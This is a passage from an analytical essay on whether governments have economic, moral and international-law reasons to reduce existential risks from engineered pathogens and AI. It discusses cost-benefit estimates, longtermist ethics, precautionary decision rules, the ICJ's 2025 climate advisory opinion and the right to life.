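The 1.85% comes mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years. He gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% for the century, which Shulman and Thornley spread evenly over ten decades. They admit that the risk may be lower in this decade than in later ones. The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on these guesses. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost.

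Citizens have not explicitly consented to this spending. American agencies infer the value of a life mainly from the extra wages that people accept for dangerous work, and a roofer who takes such a job has not agreed to a tax for wastewater monitoring. The method at least keeps spending close to what people seem to want for themselves, and a legislature would still have to approve the money. Citizens did not consent to the risk either, since nobody asked them before laboratories began to modify pathogens.

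A harder objection is that $400 billion could meet urgent needs today. Shulman and Thornley reply that the package saves American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules do. This is a fair answer for a government that counts only its own citizens. For a government that counted everyone equally, a 0.1-point cut in risk would save at least 5 million lives in expectation, at about $80,000 each, while charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for around $5,000. Those charities could not use nearly as much as $400 billion, but their best programmes would deserve the first part of it, unless the government also gave weight to the survival of later generations.

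Restricting research can sacrifice far more of its benefits than monitoring it would. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the income and health that science brings against the biological disasters it might make possible. To cancel the benefits, those disasters would have to kill an average of 0.16% of the population every year, equivalent to half of humanity once every 320 years. This is about four times the rate that domain experts forecast in a tournament on existential risk, and 77 times the rate forecast by people with strong records of prediction. A state could therefore be justified in funding wastewater monitoring but not in slowing biology as a whole.

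A national calculation also leaves out most of the people a measure would save. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the global risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but worthwhile for a coalition. Uruguay, with about 3.4 million people, could justify only about $7 billion for the same measure, even if it valued each life as highly as the United States does. States therefore have a cost-benefit reason to share the cost, although each would still prefer the others to pay.

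### Duties to people who do not yet exist

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that older ethics had no answer to modern technology because it dealt with people who live at the same time and can make claims on each other. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that responsibility follows from power. A parent has a duty to a newborn child because the child's life depends on the parent, even though the child can offer nothing in return. People alive today now have a similar power over whether humans will exist in the future. Jonas concluded that they must act only in ways compatible with the continuation of genuine human life, and applied this above all to governments.

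Jonas argued that people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity. He allowed a statesman to risk everything to escape an otherwise certain disaster, but not to achieve an improvement, and he thought most technological gambles were for the sake of improvement. When forecasts conflict, he wanted governments to give more weight to the bad ones.

Jonas argued for a duty to ensure that humanity exists at all. He accepted that possible people have no right to be born, so the duty is not owed to any of them in particular. He defended it by arguing that living things have purposes and that the existence of beings with purposes is good in itself, a step many philosophers reject. His rule of giving more weight to bad forecasts than good ones is also less helpful when a technology might either cause a catastrophe or prevent one, because there are then bad forecasts both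 for developing it and for not developing it.

Bostrom bases his case for priority on arithmetic, where Jonas relied on metaphysics. Its moral premise is that a life matters equally whenever it is lived and that, other things equal, it is better for more good lives to exist. Its factual premise is that the future could be very large. If the population stayed at a billion for the next billion years, and each person lived for a century, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. On this argument, governments should put reducing existential risk ahead of almost everything else.

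Someone who thinks nobody loses anything by never being born will reject the moral premise. Public opinion on it seems unsettled. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley describe, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

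People who accept both premises still have a problem with tiny probabilities. If the possible future is large enough, even a one in a trillion trillion chance of securing it outweighs saving a million people for certain, and any project with a speculative case for benefiting the far future could claim the whole budget. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid this conclusion. Exchanging a sure benefit for one that is vastly greater but very slightly less likely looks like a good trade, but enough such trades in a row leave only a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit. To stop, one must at some point refuse an enormous improvement because of a minute fall in probability, or else give up the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

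Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, but the problem is less serious for a government in practice than for a theory. Requiring a coherent causal account already rules out the most fanciful stories. The measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend are supposed to have at least a one in a thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe, and road safety agencies act on smaller chances. The problem returns when a government has already funded the effective measures and someone asks for another trillion dollars to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

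Shulman and Thornley call this overshoot, and it is their main reason for keeping the far future out of the public case. A government that followed the argument to its end might pay researchers to do something else, or build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. Voters would remove such a government. A retreat to averages does not necessarily help. Under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare per person, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) finds that the greatest sacrifice the present generation should make still rises in proportion to the number of future people. Ignoring everyone who lived earlier, the formula is

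maximum total cost to people now = F × (f − c)

where F is the number of future people, f is their average welfare and c is the average welfare of people now. If future people would be only 1% better off than us and there were 10<sup>16</sup> of them, the formula would demand everything we have. If they would be worse off than us, it would not justify any sacrifice to prevent extinction, which seems just as hard to accept.

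Shulman and Thornley also think the extra spending would achieve little. Many measures that reduce existential risk save present lives cheaply, so an ordinary cost-benefit policy would already fund them. Later measures then have less risk left to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and if it does, there is a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and early detection might halve the second. Either alone would remove half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

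They make an exception for refuges, which would save few people now but might allow humanity to recover. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year for the sake of later generations, the government would be justified in spending $1.65 billion a year. Advocates could try to persuade people to pay more, but the government should not spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

Ord does not accept that the argument overshoots. In *The Precipice* (2020) he gives several reasons to protect humanity, and only some of them depend on the number of future lives. For example, earlier generations handed down a civilisation that they expected their successors to continue, and a generation that let it end would fail them too. Many moral views can treat extinction as especially bad without demanding unlimited sacrifice, just as most people think parents should give up a lot for their children, but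 not everything. I think this answers the claim that concern for the future *must* overshoot, but it gives a government no figure for how much sacrifice is enough.

### Acting when nobody knows the odds

All the calculations so far need a probability, and for a new technology there may be no reliable one. The American judge Richard Posner proposed a partial remedy in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which examines four risks that could at worst end advanced civilisation, including asteroid impacts (Parson, *The Big One*, 2007). He suggested working backwards from what a government already spends. If it refuses to pay $100 million a year for a measure that would remove a danger, and the loss would be $1,000 trillion, it is behaving as though the annual probability were below one in 10 million. Officials can then say whether they believe the probability is that low. The method exposes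 careless neglect, but it still requires putting a monetary value on the end of civilisation.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst cases might dominate the calculation of expected losses from climate change. Under a bell curve, the probability of an outcome falls much faster than its severity rises, so extreme outcomes add little to the average loss. Under a distribution with a "fat tail", the probability falls slowly. Suppose a loss of 1 has a probability of one half, a loss of 2 one quarter, a loss of 4 one eighth, and so on. Each possibility adds one half to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. Weitzman showed that fat tails can arise simply because people have too little data to know how variable the world is. If welfare also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should be willing to pay almost anything to be safe.

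William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result depends on those special assumptions, and Weitzman himself accepted that one has to cap the possible loss somewhere. The choice of cap largely determines the answer. Similarly, the imagined planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would give up almost all consumption to avoid human extinction if sufficiently averse to risk. Even at LeCun's very low estimate of the danger from AI, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, which for the United States is around $2 trillion, about fifty times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. An economist's assumptions about risk can therefore lead to overshoot, as can concern for distant generations.

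Nassim Taleb and colleagues go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They treat irreversible ruin as an infinite harm, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite gain. But if a ban on modified crops had any chance of contributing to a ruinous famine, the ban would also carry an infinite expected harm, and the comparison would give no answer. Benefits therefore have to count at some level of risk, and *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* concedes that a limit far below one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year might be too strict, given the knowledge gained from experiments.

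Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has tried to keep the precaution without the infinity. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, observed that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected cost of catastrophes, and that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Where a harm is irreversible but poorly understood, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, from the same year, recommends paying to keep open the option of preventing it later. For catastrophes whose probability nobody can assign, he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which officials compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024) he sets out when it makes most sense:

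1. Officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The worst outcome of one option is much worse than the worst outcome of the other.
3. The possible gains from the two options do not differ hugely.
4. Choosing the safer option does not itself cause extremely significant losses.

When all of these conditions hold, a prudent government has good reason to take the option with the better worst case. Sunstein builds on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner. Gardiner imagines a choice between one option that brings either $100 or a bullet and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid risking the bullet. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which rules out invented dangers.

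Whether a government should follow maximin depends largely on the possible gains and losses. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, maximin would require a ban, and Sunstein thinks a government could sensibly ignore the rule. He also imagines a society facing many catastrophic dangers of unknown probability and many lesser ones that are likely to happen. It could spend everything on removing one catastrophic danger and have nothing left to address a serious harm with a 90% chance of occurring, so present needs limit the use of the rule. Sunstein also notes that earlier writers' examples of good cases for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

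AI probably meets the condition about unknown odds, since expert estimates differ widely. It is less clear that restraint has the better worst case, because a government that gave up advanced AI might face a pandemic that AI could have stopped, or a less careful state might build the technology first. The possible gains are also very large, and Sunstein warns that removing the worst case would sacrifice much of the money, health and safety AI might bring.

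His conditions are easier to meet if the choice is between building the most dangerous systems now and building them later. A permanent ban would give up all their benefits, whereas a delay of a few years would give up only the benefits from those years, and researchers could use the time to learn more about the odds. People would still die because of the delay if those systems would have produced cures sooner. The delay would also protect nobody if development moved to another country, so a government that wanted to delay for these reasons would need to know whether other governments would delay too.

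## The duty in international law to prevent harm beyond a state's borders

A government that rejects the moral arguments may still have a legal duty to act. The duty to prevent significant harm is the rule of international law that comes closest to covering dangerous technologies. It requires a state to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from seriously harming other states or the shared environment. The duty is part of customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, so it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

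The International Court of Justice gave its fullest account of the duty on 23 July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change. The request for the opinion did not cover viruses or AI. But the court had to explain how the duty applies to a worldwide danger that no state can remove alone, so the opinion is the best guide to how the duty might apply to other such dangers.

### From fumes to greenhouse gases

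The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) traces the duty to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in the United States. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that lets fumes do damage in another state. The rule applied only if the damage was serious and the proof of it "clear and convincing". A private company ran the smelter, but the arbitrators held Canada responsible for the damage.

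The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It held that every state has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory "to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

In its 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice recognised a general obligation on states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of "areas beyond national control", such as the high seas. This extended the duty beyond disputes between neighbouring states.

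The Pulp Mills judgment of 2010 also concerned two neighbours. Argentina had complained about pulp mills that Uruguay authorised on the river between them. The court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and must assess the effects of a risky industrial project beforehand. It found that Uruguay had broken its obligation to inform Argentina in time, but that Argentina had not proved that the one mill in operation caused unlawful pollution.

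The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases in May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states. It treated the gases as marine pollution and called the required standard of care stringent. By then, the UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. Pacific law students had begun the campaign for that request, and Vanuatu's government had taken it up. The International Court of Justice answered unanimously, as it had in only four earlier advisory opinions in nearly 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law.

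### What triggers the duty

The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm. "Significant" is a much lower threshold than "existential", and the pollution of a single river can meet it. The duty applies before any harm has happened, and a state must also consider what its present activities might cause in the distant future.

To decide whether a risk is serious enough to trigger the duty, a state must consider the probability and gravity of the harm together. The court took this test from the 2024 tribunal and added that the required standard of conduct becomes more demanding as probability and gravity increase. Germany's constitutional court said in the collider case that greater possible harm lowers the probability at which a state must act, but the international judges did not say how far gravity can make up for a low probability. A one in a thousand chance of extinction might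 therefore trigger the duty, but the judges' wording alone does not establish this.

The court agreed with an earlier ruling from the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the danger is uncertain. The judges thus used the precautionary principle as a guide to how a state should perform a duty it already has, which weakens the argument by Druzin and colleagues that the principle helps oblige states to regulate AI. Used this way, the principle means governments should not wait for proof if the duty to prevent harm already covers AI, but it cannot extend that duty to AI.

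### What a diligent state has to do

The duty is an obligation of conduct, so the standard is due diligence, which the court defined by quoting its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) points out that due diligence is not a duty in its own right, so anyone who accuses a state of carelessness must identify an obligation that the state performed carelessly. The test is also objective, so a government cannot meet it just by declaring its own efforts adequate.

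In practice, the court expects a state to do several things:

- **Regulate.** The state needs laws, administrative procedures and an enforcement system for the dangerous activity, and it must check that they work. The rules have to cover private companies as well as public bodies.
- **Investigate.** It must actively look for the scientific information it needs to judge the risk. A poor state that cannot obtain or use this information may have an excuse.
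- **Use the available technology.** Where a readily available technology can reduce the risk, the state should use it, with caution if the technology brings risks of its own.
- **Follow current standards.** Relevant standards can come from treaties, from custom, or from recommended practices that are not binding.
- **Assess projects in advance.** Customary law does not prescribe the content of an assessment. Each state decides what to examine, taking account of the size of the project and its likely effects.
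- **Notify and consult.** If a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm to others, the state may have to tell them and discuss it in good faith.

How much a state must do depends on its means. Developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide that fossil fuels and industry released between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4%. The court nevertheless placed states along a range rather than in two groups, and said that the requirements become heavier as a state grows richer. Even a poor state must do what it can, and limited means do not justify undue delay.

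For the climate, the court raised the standard to "stringent", with a heightened degree of vigilance, but the obligation is still one of conduct.

The judges also recognised a separate customary duty to co-operate in protecting the environment. They connected it with the duty to prevent harm because "unco-ordinated individual efforts by States may not lead to a meaningful result". States do not have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to agree on appropriate forms of collective action and keep reviewing whether existing agreements still serve their purpose. For the climate, this duty provides a legal basis for arguing that states must seek joint action because their separate efforts are insufficient. A government cannot refuse to negotiate on the ground that its own efforts will fail. If it negotiates sincerely and the others refuse, it has probably met this part of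 its duty.

### How treaties fill in the details

Some states told the International Court of Justice that the climate treaties contained all their obligations on climate change and displaced the general rules of customary law. The judges disagreed because they found no conflict between the treaties and customary law, and no sign that the parties had meant to exclude it. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, concludes that the United States remains bound by the customary duty after leaving the Paris Agreement. The American withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

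The judges still took most of the detail from the treaties. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each party must prepare, publish and maintain a national plan for cutting emissions. This is an obligation of result. About 170 parties had missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest plans, according to Foster. Each new plan must be more demanding than the last and reflect the party's highest possible ambition, and together the parties' plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Each party must then make its best efforts to carry out its plan.

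In the court's view, a state that fully complies with the treaties in good faith probably meets most of its customary duty too. A state outside the treaties can meet the duty by co-operating in an equivalent way. If it doesn't, it has "the full burden" of showing that its policies are lawful. Foster wonders whether the court meant to reverse the usual rule that the complaining state must prove its case.

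The court described people alive now as trustees who must pass on dignified living conditions, and said that governments should give due regard to the interests of future generations when they carry out their obligations. But it treated this as a guide to interpreting existing duties. Judge Sebutinde would have gone further and held that states owe customary duties to future generations themselves.

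The court left open two questions that matter for new technologies. It did not say when the climate duties began, which would depend partly on when governments understood the science well enough. It also declined to consider what a state owes for damage from activities that international law allows. If a government regulated a laboratory with due care and a virus escaped anyway, the victims might have no claim under the rules the court set out.

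### Who may complain about a breach

Ordinarily the injured state makes the claim. The court held, however, that the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate is owed to all states (*erga omnes*), because they all have an interest in protecting the atmosphere and the high seas. Any state can therefore accuse another of breaching it. Foster reports that scholars regard this as the first time the court has accepted that any state may invoke responsibility for breach of such an obligation, as the International Law Commission proposed in 2001.

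A state that has suffered no injury can demand less than an injured state can. Landlocked Mongolia, for example, could demand that a large emitter stop a breach, promise not to repeat it, and compensate a flooded island, but it could not claim money for itself.

The state in breach must still perform its original duty. It must end the unlawful conduct, which might mean repealing a law or, in Foster's example, cancelling oil and gas licences. It may have to give assurances that it will not repeat the breach. It must also repair any damage it caused, by restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or giving what lawyers call satisfaction, such as a formal apology.

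Whether a state can be in breach before anyone suffers harm is crucial when the danger might kill everyone. The 2025 opinion suggests that it can. The judges said that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to the state, "whether the act causes harm or not", and gave as examples failing to regulate emissions and failing to assess a project. But in the 2007 Bosnia case the same court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs, and the International Law Commission had taken a similar view of duties to prevent an event. Because climate change was already causing harm in 2025, the judges did not need to reconcile the two positions. A state complaining about a catastrophe that has not happened would be safer relying on the duties to assess, notify and consult, because Uruguay's case shows that a state can breach them without proof of pollution.

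### How the court dealt with many causes

Climate change comes from the sum of emissions over many decades, and some governments argued that a duty developed for smelters and rivers could not apply to it. The court replied that a risk of significant harm can come from the cumulative effect of many acts, even if each is insignificant alone and nobody can easily say what share belongs to which state. Each state must therefore consider how its activities add to everyone else's. (Whether a state can excuse itself by saying that its own share is too small to matter is a separate issue.)

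Some governments argued that responsibility could not be assigned to any one state. The judges answered that the unlawful act is the state's own failure to take proper measures, including measures to limit private emissions. Scientists can calculate each state's total emissions, past and present. An injured state may bring a claim against one wrongdoer without suing all the others.

A court can find a breach without proof that it caused any particular damage, but a claim for compensation requires that proof. Some participants said that causation was impossible to prove for climate change, while others wanted the court to presume it. The court rejected both positions and kept its usual test, a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The claimant must show that human-caused warming produced the damaging event or made it worse, and that some of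 the damage can be traced to the particular state. Scientific evidence can often settle the first point, but the second depends on the facts of each case.

Suppose a flood does $100 million of damage on an island, and scientists attribute 40% of it to human-caused warming. The defendant produced 5% of all the emissions responsible, and a fifth of those emissions resulted from its breaches. If judges divided the damage in proportion, they would award

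$100 million × 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.20 = $400,000

The numbers are invented, and the court has not adopted any method of division. But the example shows how a provable causal connection can still lead to a small award. The last factor would also be hard to establish, because much of what a state emits is lawful.

When the exact damage is uncertain, judges can in exceptional cases award a single overall sum. Foster cites the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which sought about $13 billion from Uganda for damage from an armed conflict and received $325 million. She suggests that hopes for climate litigation should perhaps be lowered, and that a particularly prudent reader might expect a declaration that the defendant broke the law, a rough sum of this kind, or both. A defendant might also argue that the court cannot judge its conduct without judging states that have not agreed to take part.

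If investigators could trace an engineered virus to one laboratory, nobody would need to divide responsibility for the damage among 190 countries, as they would for climate change. Competition between states to build advanced AI is closer to the climate case, since each state's programme may push the others to hurry, but no one can measure each state's contribution to the risk the way they can measure its emissions.

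### Whether the word "existential" did legal work

The word "existential" was prominent in public accounts of the opinion. Inter Press Service's *Climate Change An Existential Threat To Humanity, Urges Action* (2025) put it in the headline, and *Climate*, from UNRIC, the UN's information service for Western Europe, quoted the phrase "urgent and existential threat". ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, a summary from a network of environmental lawyers, sets out the duties and the consequences of breach without using the word.

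The passages that matter most for the comparison are these:

| Paragraph | What the court wrote | What the passage decides |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | The consequences of climate change show an "urgent and existential threat" | Nothing; it sums up the scientific background |
| 95 | A broad scope suits a challenge of "civilizational proportions" (a phrase from the General Assembly) | Supports a wide reading of the questions |
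| 137–138 | The risk is "indisputably established", universal and urgent | Makes the standard of due diligence stringent |
| 275 | The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of harm | Sets the general rule |
| 456 | Climate change is "an existential problem of planetary proportions" | Nothing; it introduces remarks on the limits of law |

In paragraphs 137 and 138, the judges based the stringent standard on settled science, on urgency, and on the fact that every state both contributes to the risk and is exposed to it. Their argument depends mainly on the finding that the risk is indisputable. None of these grounds requires a threat to humanity's survival, so deleting the word "existential" from paragraphs 73 and 456 would change neither the standard nor the reasons for it.

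The best argument that the label mattered concerns the scope of the opinion. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States* connects the description in paragraph 73 with the court's decision to examine every activity that adds to emissions. That decision brought the production, licensing and subsidising of fossil fuels into the opinion. But the judges had already based it on the wording of the General Assembly's questions and the broad scientific definition of the climate system. They added only afterwards that a wide scope was "particularly apt" for a problem of such magnitude, so the size of the threat confirmed the result but probably did not determine it.

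The idea may still have influenced the judges in ways they did not write down. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, thinks their unanimity shows they felt the seriousness of the moment, including the existential threat of climate change. This is plausible, but a future claimant cannot cite a judge's unstated motives as law.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The threat to survival left it uncertain whether a prohibition applied. If lawyers cite survival as a reason to strengthen a state's duties, others will probably cite it to argue for weaker ones.

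The severity of the harm remains part of the test, so a credible risk of extinction would count heavily. But a lawyer would still have to show how likely the harm is and how it would occur, and calling the risk "existential" does not establish either.

### Whether the duty covers engineered viruses and AI

The 2025 opinion decides only questions about greenhouse gases. The argument for extending the duty to other dangers starts from its origins in cases on other subjects. States at the climate hearings traced the environmental rule partly to the Corfu Channel case, which was about naval mines. The court took its definition of diligence from a genocide case, and it cited the case on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran as authority on when a state must answer for failing to control private people. On this view, the environmental duty is one application of a wider principle that a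 state may not knowingly let its territory become a source of serious harm to others, and that principle would also apply to a dangerous laboratory.

The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility, support this argument. They cover harm to persons, property or the environment, and the risks they address include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". They apply only to harm from an activity's physical consequences, so they would not cover an AI system that ruined another country's currency, but extinction would plainly qualify. States have never made the articles a treaty, but the court cited their commentary in 2025.

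An engineered virus fits the duty fairly well even without the wider principle. In 1996 the court said that the environment represents "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings". A contagious virus physically crosses borders and makes people ill. Suppose a government allowed a laboratory to make influenza more transmissible, never assessed the risk of escape and told nobody abroad. If the virus escaped and killed people in a neighbouring country, the case would resemble Trail Smelter more closely than climate change does. The neighbour's main problem would be proving where the virus came from, as the continuing disagreement over the origin of Covid-19 shows.

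AI is a harder case because the court relied on a scientific consensus that arguably doesn't exist for AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has 195 member countries, whose representatives approve its summaries line by line, and the states before the court agreed that its reports were the best available science. AI researchers disagree about whether the danger is close to zero or very large. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI, whose findings might eventually play a similar role, but only if governments accept them.

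This criticism defeats the claim that states owe *stringent* diligence over AI today. It is less effective against a more modest duty, because the court required states to respond to plausible indications of risk and to look for the missing scientific evidence themselves. A government with leading AI developers in its territory could hardly call the warnings of hundreds of researchers implausible. There is more agreement about dangerous biological research. Experts accept that a new virus can cause a pandemic, although they dispute how likely a given experiment is to start one.

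Critics also point out that no treaty sets out what a careful state should do about AI. In the climate case, judges could compare a government's plans with the 1.5°C goal. Without an agreed goal for AI, "all the means at its disposal" could mean a licensing system, a limit on computing power or a total ban. The rules for biology are again more developed. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits germ weapons, and the International Health Regulations require states to report dangerous outbreaks, though neither limits how risky a peaceful experiment may be. Advocates can reply that non-binding standards count as evidence of due diligence, and that the absence of a treaty may be a reason to negotiate. But a judge who chose a technical limit for AI would be close to making law, which the court says it may not do.

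The most important dispute may be whether the customary duty is essentially about the environment or covers any serious harm to other states, however it is caused. Before the 2025 opinion, states generally agreed that they must prevent serious environmental harm but disagreed about whether this included harm to the climate. They have not accepted a similar duty to prevent catastrophes from AI. If the existing duty is essentially environmental, advocates of a duty covering AI need new evidence of what states do and believe. If it is broader, they need only apply it to new facts, as the court did for the climate. The older cases give the broader view real support, but no international court has yet adopted it for AI.

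An advisory opinion does not bind states, but a unanimous one is strong evidence of customary law, which does. However, an opinion on greenhouse gases is only indirect evidence of states' duties regarding other technologies, and an accusing state would still need a court with jurisdiction over the accused state. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both sides have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI or dangerous biology without either country's consent.

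Under current law, a state that permits dangerous virus research probably has to assess the risk, regulate the laboratory and warn other states if the danger could reach them. There is a weaker but reasonable argument that a state hosting leading AI developers breaches its duty if it refuses to investigate the danger or discuss it with other governments. The opinion gives much less support to the claim that either state must stop the work, because the court left governments considerable freedom to choose how to prevent harm even where the science was beyond dispute.

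## Whether the right to life obliges states to prevent extinction

If the duty to prevent harm abroad covers only environmental harm, it does not cover AI. The right to life has no such limit, because it protects people whatever is threatening them. Druzin and colleagues rely on it for their claim that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument has four steps:

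1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but they do not exclude it.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting on a threat of serious or irreversible harm.
3. The precautionary principle informs the right to life, so a state's duty to protect life covers grave threats that are still uncertain.
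4. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Druzin and colleagues are right that experts generally agree the risk is not zero, but their argument needs more than that. Such agreement would not have satisfied the German judges in the collider case. The argument is stronger if it relies on the many researchers who put the risk from AI at several per cent, though the problems with its legal steps are harder to fix.

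### What the precautionary principle requires

In 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference the following year. The principle's wording is mandatory, but it refers only to measures against environmental degradation.

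Lawyers disagree about how far the precautionary principle extends. It appears in treaties on the climate, biodiversity and chemicals, and a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement allows provisional health measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. A European Union court has applied it to health and consumer safety as a general principle of EU law. But a WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle, and in 2011 the law of the sea tribunal saw only "a trend" in that direction. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, under general international law, it applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite this contrary authority in footnotes, but their main text is more confident.

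The principle also has a strong form and a weak form. Under the strong form, anyone who wants to carry out a hazardous activity must first prove that it is safe. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) says that activities should not proceed until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would be harmless. Applied to AI, the strong form would require a company to show, before releasing a system, that it could not cause a catastrophe. Nobody yet knows how to prove this for a system more capable than people, so the strong form might amount to a ban on such systems.

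Druzin and colleagues think it is logical for AI developers to bear the burden of proof, because they have most of the relevant information. But they concede that the strong form of the precautionary principle, which would require this, "has not yet received sufficient international support". In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice held that precaution might help to interpret the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay but did not reverse the burden of proof. This ruling makes it difficult to argue that states have already agreed to reverse the burden for AI without a treaty, though they could still agree to do so in one.

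The weak form of the precautionary principle allows a government to restrict a technology while the science is uncertain. In a case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body said that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A state that banned imports of a dangerous AI system could defend the ban in a trade dispute in the same way. However, permission to regulate AI does not imply a duty to regulate it.

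The argument therefore depends on a middle reading, in which precaution is part of the due diligence a state already owes. The International Court of Justice treated precaution this way in its climate opinion. In a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that authorities had to act once they knew of serious scientific information about potential risks to health. This reading has the best support of the three, but it requires a separate source for the duty itself. Druzin and colleagues derive that duty from the right to life.

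### The duty to protect life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 parties, protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the treaty and publishes interpretations that carry considerable weight but do not bind states. Its *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, interprets Article 6 as requiring states to exercise due diligence to protect life against "reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies. Under this interpretation, a state may be in breach even if nobody dies, but it only has to take reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden on it.

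Much of this helps the argument about AI, because private companies build most of the leading systems and a remedy after extinction would be useless. The duty also covers threats that do not come from people. As Druzin and colleagues point out, the committee includes disease among the threats to life that states should address, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters such as mudslides. An AI system that had escaped human control would fit within the duty at least as easily.

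The committee tells states to pay "due regard to the precautionary approach", but only in a paragraph on the environment. Druzin and colleagues extend this to other large and uncertain threats, arguing that courts must interpret rights in a way that makes them effective. They quote Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of the general comment, as saying that states have to deal with the causes of a violation and cannot wait until the last minute. Extending the precautionary approach in this way is reasonable, but the committee has not done so. The general comment also discusses autonomous and nuclear weapons, so the committee had dangerous technologies in mind and still recommended precaution only for the environment.

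Advocates might do better to leave out the precautionary principle and argue from foreseeability alone, which would avoid the dispute about the status of precaution in international law. A threat can be reasonably foreseeable without being certain. A council that leaves a rotten tree standing over a playground can foresee an injury, although it cannot know whether the tree will fall. The argument would need better evidence, though, because a risk is not reasonably foreseeable just because it is above zero, and the committee has not said how likely a threat must be.

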